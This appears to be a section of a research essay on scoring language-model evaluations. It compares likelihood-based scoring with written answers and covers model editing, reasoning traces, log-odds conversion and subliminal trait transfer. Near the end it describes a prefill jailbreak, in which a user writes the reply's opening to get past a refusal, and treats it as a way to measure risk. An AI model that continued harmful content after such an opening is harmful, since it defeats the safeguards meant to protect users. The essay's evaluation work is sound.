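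Some replies opened with a word such as "Sure", and others were refusals. The smallest Llama 2 refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, but comparing letter probabilities still gives it an answer to each one. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch in the survey for five of the six models but did not remove it. When shown the sample reply "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 gave C the highest probability of any letter about 85% of the time, but its written answers were spread more evenly.

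Similar accuracies can hide these differences. Mixtral scored 66.3% on MMLU when graded on its written answers and 65.9% when graded on its first tokens, but the two answers differed on one question in eleven.

The gap is sometimes much larger. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports a mismatch rate of 56.8% for Gemma 7B. The model scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answer. Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:", so the letter came later. Reading the third token instead helped only slightly. For the models with high mismatch rates, the written answers also changed less than the first-token answers when the options were reordered.

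Newer models can have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested one set of weights, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers, but 21.1% when the program compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of a chat reply, below the 25% expected from guessing. A conventional likelihood test with a plain prompt and five solved examples gave 75.8%, so the 21.1% came from reading the wrong position rather than from using likelihoods. The gap between the written and first-position scores was 12.6 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Likelihood scoring may still disadvantage models more generally, since *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports lower scores with it than with written answers on every multiple-choice benchmark tested.

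Supplying the start of the reply fixes much of the position problem. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. When they started the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", this rose to 99.3%. For Phi-4-14B it rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. On three other benchmarks, accuracy with the supplied opening was often as high as accuracy on freely written answers. But the comparison used overall accuracy, so individual answers may still have differed, as Mixtral's did.

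Book-SORT also supplied the opening of the reply, and it scored every model at the same position. Its comparison between models is therefore sound in this respect, but it applies only to replies that begin with that opening.

### Choosing between candidates and writing an answer

A model can favour the correct answer over the listed alternatives and still write something else. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha et al., 2026) tested four base models on who held positions such as head of state or chief executive. It looked at cases where a model gave a former holder a higher probability than the current one when the question had no date, but gave the current holder at least a minimum probability when the question included one. Adding the date made the current holder the more probable of the two in 61% to 81% of these cases. This doesn't show that the model would write the current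 holder's name, because that name can be more probable than the former holder's even if both are improbable. The log-ratio score has the same limitation because it leaves out the total probability of the allowed answers.

*Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam et al., 2025) tested whether models refer to people with the correct pronouns, both by comparing the probabilities of different pronouns and by checking which pronouns the models wrote in free text. It adapted three datasets so that each could be used with both methods. Across six models, the two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items. On one dataset, the correlation between them was close to zero for nearly every model and pronoun, so passing the probability test on an item was almost no help in predicting whether the model would write the correct pronoun there.

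### The gap in model-editing results

Research on model editing shows how much a favourable scoring method can raise results. Model editing changes a particular fact in a trained model, such as the name of someone's spouse. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions, and tested six editing methods on three models, using questions each model had originally got wrong. Average success was about 96% under the usual scoring in editing research and about 39% under ordinary question answering.

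The usual method gave the model only the question and used teacher forcing, so the model predicted each answer token from the correct preceding tokens. The score was the share of positions where the model's most probable token was the correct one, and scoring stopped at the length of the correct answer. In the ordinary test, the prompt included task instructions, the model continued from its own tokens until it stopped naturally, and a second model judged whether the answer was correct.

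Yang and colleagues changed these settings separately on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions and five editing methods. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, when each setting is switched to the ordinary one, averaged over the five methods. The two columns differ only in whether the instructions come first or last.

| Change in scoring | Instructions added first | Instructions added last |
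| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting success | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| Add task instructions | −16.6 | +4.7 |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | −19.2 | −4.0 |
| Judge the whole answer instead of counting matching tokens | −6.8 | −2.5 |
| Let the model stop naturally | −20.0 | −60.9 |
| Final success | 34.4% | 34.4% |

How much of the drop each setting explains depends on the other settings. Without instructions in the prompt, the edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing, so natural stopping accounts for almost the whole drop. One model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. Another correctly began "April 1st" but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". With instructions, the models stopped more reliably, and teacher forcing and natural stopping each account for about a third of the drop.

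This was an error in the editing score, which differs from likelihood scoring. Both use teacher forcing, but the editing score counts the positions where the model's top choice is the correct token, while likelihood scoring multiplies the correct tokens' probabilities, which gives the exact probability of generating the answer from that point under plain sampling. If the top choice is correct at three of four positions, the editing score is 75%, although greedy decoding would never produce the answer. If the top choice is correct at all four positions with a probability of 0.6 each, the editing score is 100% and greedy decoding produces the answer, but sampling produces it only 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

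Like the editing score, likelihood scoring normally ignores what the model would write after the answer. Including the probability of the token that ends the reply would fix this if the model is supposed to stop there.

### When likelier answers are correct

A written answer with a higher probability also isn't necessarily more likely to be correct. In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) compared probability with correctness on six benchmarks, using Qwen and Olmo models and eight ways of generating text. For each benchmark, they divided the answers into ten groups by log-probability and correlated each group's average log-probability with its accuracy.

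For Qwen3-8B-Base, the correlation was nearly perfect on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. It was positive but weaker on four benchmarks covering science, medicine, programming and general knowledge, and negative on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about its output. Models trained further after pretraining had mostly positive correlations, including small ones on IFEval. Averaging within groups removes most of the scatter, so even a nearly perfect correlation doesn't mean that log-probability is a reliable guide to a single answer.

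The relationship between an answer's probability and its correctness mostly disappeared among repeated answers to the same question. Those correlations were centred on zero, with a positive average only on MATH500. A plausible explanation is that models give higher probabilities to their answers on easy questions, which they also tend to get right, but these probabilities don't reliably separate better attempts at the same question from worse ones. Settings that produced more probable text raised accuracy about as often as they lowered it.

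*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found something similar at the start of a reply. When the researchers forced models to begin with each of the 20 most probable first tokens, the tokens' probabilities fell steeply with rank, but the share of correct replies usually stayed fairly flat. For one base model, however, that share fell from 70% with the top token to 55% with the twentieth.

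These results mostly concern long written solutions, and they are a reason not to treat the log-probability of one worked solution as a measure of how often the model solves the problem. When the answer is just the letter A or B, a higher probability for the correct letter does mean that the model samples it more often.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a trace *z* before its answer *y*. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) defines the overall probability of an answer to a question *x* as a sum over all possible traces:

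$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

When a model reasons before answering, its probability of giving the correct answer *y* is an average over all the reasoning traces it could write, weighted by how likely each trace is. An ordinary likelihood test instead measures the probability of *y* immediately after the question. There are too many traces to sum over, so a researcher has to sample some and average the probability of *y* after each one.

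By the end of a trace, the reasoning has usually determined the answer. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), the researchers replaced each trace with traces of similar length from other questions, and the average probability of the original answer fell in every model. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) provides a way to track this process by recomputing the answer probabilities after each step of the trace. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked five models for trial answers during their reasoning and found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had first reached its final answer.

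Probabilities at the end of a trace can therefore be extreme. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), researchers asked vision-language models to reason and answer repeatedly in one conversation. After one round, the answer's log-probability was close to zero, or a probability close to 1. The study also found that mentioning an answer more often in a trace tended to make it more probable, even when it was wrong.

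Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm is therefore important. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.99 after four traces and 0.01 after a fifth. The average probability is 0.79, close to the four correct answers in five that the model would give. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.39, because the one low probability dominates the average.

Reasoning also brings back the random variation within each question that log-probabilities normally remove. If the correct answer's probability is nearly 0 or 1 after every trace, averaging it is almost the same as counting correct answers. Suppose a model is right half the time on every question and fine-tuning raises the log-odds of a correct final answer by 0.1. Detecting this with 80% power at the 5% level takes about 6,300 traces from each model, for example ten on each of 630 questions. Scoring both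 models after the same fixed traces would be much less noisy, but it would miss any effect of fine-tuning on the reasoning. If a service returns no log-probabilities, as *MORABLES* (2025) reports for two reasoning models, counting final answers is the only option.

Counting correct answers in a model's written output can also understate its accuracy. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested five small models on ARC-Challenge. The models scored between 71% and 90% when they answered directly, but between 10% and 20% when the prompt asked for reasoning. Most of the drop came from the scoring rule, which checked for the letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. A length limit can also lower scores. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens with reasoning switched on, the model used all of them for reasoning and scored 8.4% on a mathematics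 test.

### Converting a shift into a rate

To find out what a shift means for behaviour, a researcher can convert it into a change in how often the model gives the answer. If the answer has probability *p* and its log-odds rise by δ, the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

| Starting rate | Log-odds rise by 0.1 | Log-odds rise by 1 | Log-odds rise by 8.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
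| 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 84% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23.2% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73.1% | 99.98% |

Adding 0.1 to an answer's log-odds raises its probability most at 50%, by 2.5 percentage points. If the answer is rare, the same change raises its probability by about a tenth of its value, however rare it is.

Converting log-odds to a probability gives the rate at which the model writes the answer only if the log-odds compare that answer with everything else the model could write. If they compare it only with a list of allowed answers, the conversion gives the answer's share of the list's total probability. Multiplying this share by that total gives the rate at that position, but only for replies that begin with the supplied opening.

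The researcher should also convert each question's log-odds to a probability before averaging. Suppose the correct answer starts at 50% on half the questions and at 0.1% on the rest. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds of every question raises the average probability by 1.25 percentage points. Converting the average log-odds instead would give a rise of only 0.3 points.

Sampling settings also affect how often the model writes the correct answer. With two possible answers, a temperature of 0.5 doubles the log-odds, so a log-odds shift of 0.1 becomes 0.2 and raises an answer's probability from 50% to 55%. The same setting reduces an answer with a probability of 0.1% to about one reply in a million. Under greedy decoding, the shift changes the output only if it changes which token is most likely.

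### A large shift from a very low baseline

Experiments on subliminal learning show how much log-odds depend on the starting rate. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, actor or politician, and had it continue sequences of numbers or chess moves. They then fine-tuned a student with the same starting weights as the teacher on 10,000 of these sequences, and a matched control on sequences from a teacher without the instruction.

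A log-odds ratio is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the two rates. When asked about politicians, the Qwen2.5-7B control named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of replies, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. The log-odds ratio, which is the student's log-odds minus the control's, is about 8.6. If the control's rate had been 20%, the student's 78% would have given a ratio of only about 2.7. A rise from 0.06% to 0.6% would have given almost as much, 2.3, although few users would notice it.

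A very low baseline is also hard to measure by counting replies. The researchers sampled 5,000 replies per condition, so a baseline of 0.06% is only three replies. Chance variation in a count of three would allow a log-odds ratio from about 7.6 to 10.3. Reading the probability of the name directly would avoid this counting error.

A model can give the target answer more often partly because it refuses fewer questions. The Qwen control refused 20% to 25% of the questions about politicians, and the refusal rate fell after training on the trait data. A log-ratio score over a list of politicians' names would not measure this change. The effect also varied a lot between models and traits. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on sequences from teachers with a preference for those animals.

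### When a small shift matters

If a model gives the right answer 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, it gives 25,000 more correct answers in a million replies to the same kind of question. For a single user asking a single question, the difference is arguably too small to matter.

For rare and harmful answers, a much smaller absolute change can matter. If a model gives dangerous instructions in 0.1% of replies, a rise of 0.1 in the log-odds adds about 105 dangerous replies per million. Detecting this rise by sampling would take about 1.5 million replies from each model, but using log-probabilities could take far fewer questions. The researcher would still need to score the main wordings of the harmful answer and check whether the model would start such a reply on its own.

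In some settings, the supplied-start probability is itself what we want to measure. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted their method from an attack in which a user writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "Sure! Here's the answer:", to get past a refusal. If users can do this, the probability of a harmful continuation after that opening directly measures the risk, even if the model never writes the opening unprompted.

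The sceptic's objection also doesn't apply when the question is whether the model learned anything at all, as in Book-SORT. A reliable difference of 0.004 nats between suitably matched models would be evidence of some memory for order even if no user could notice it.
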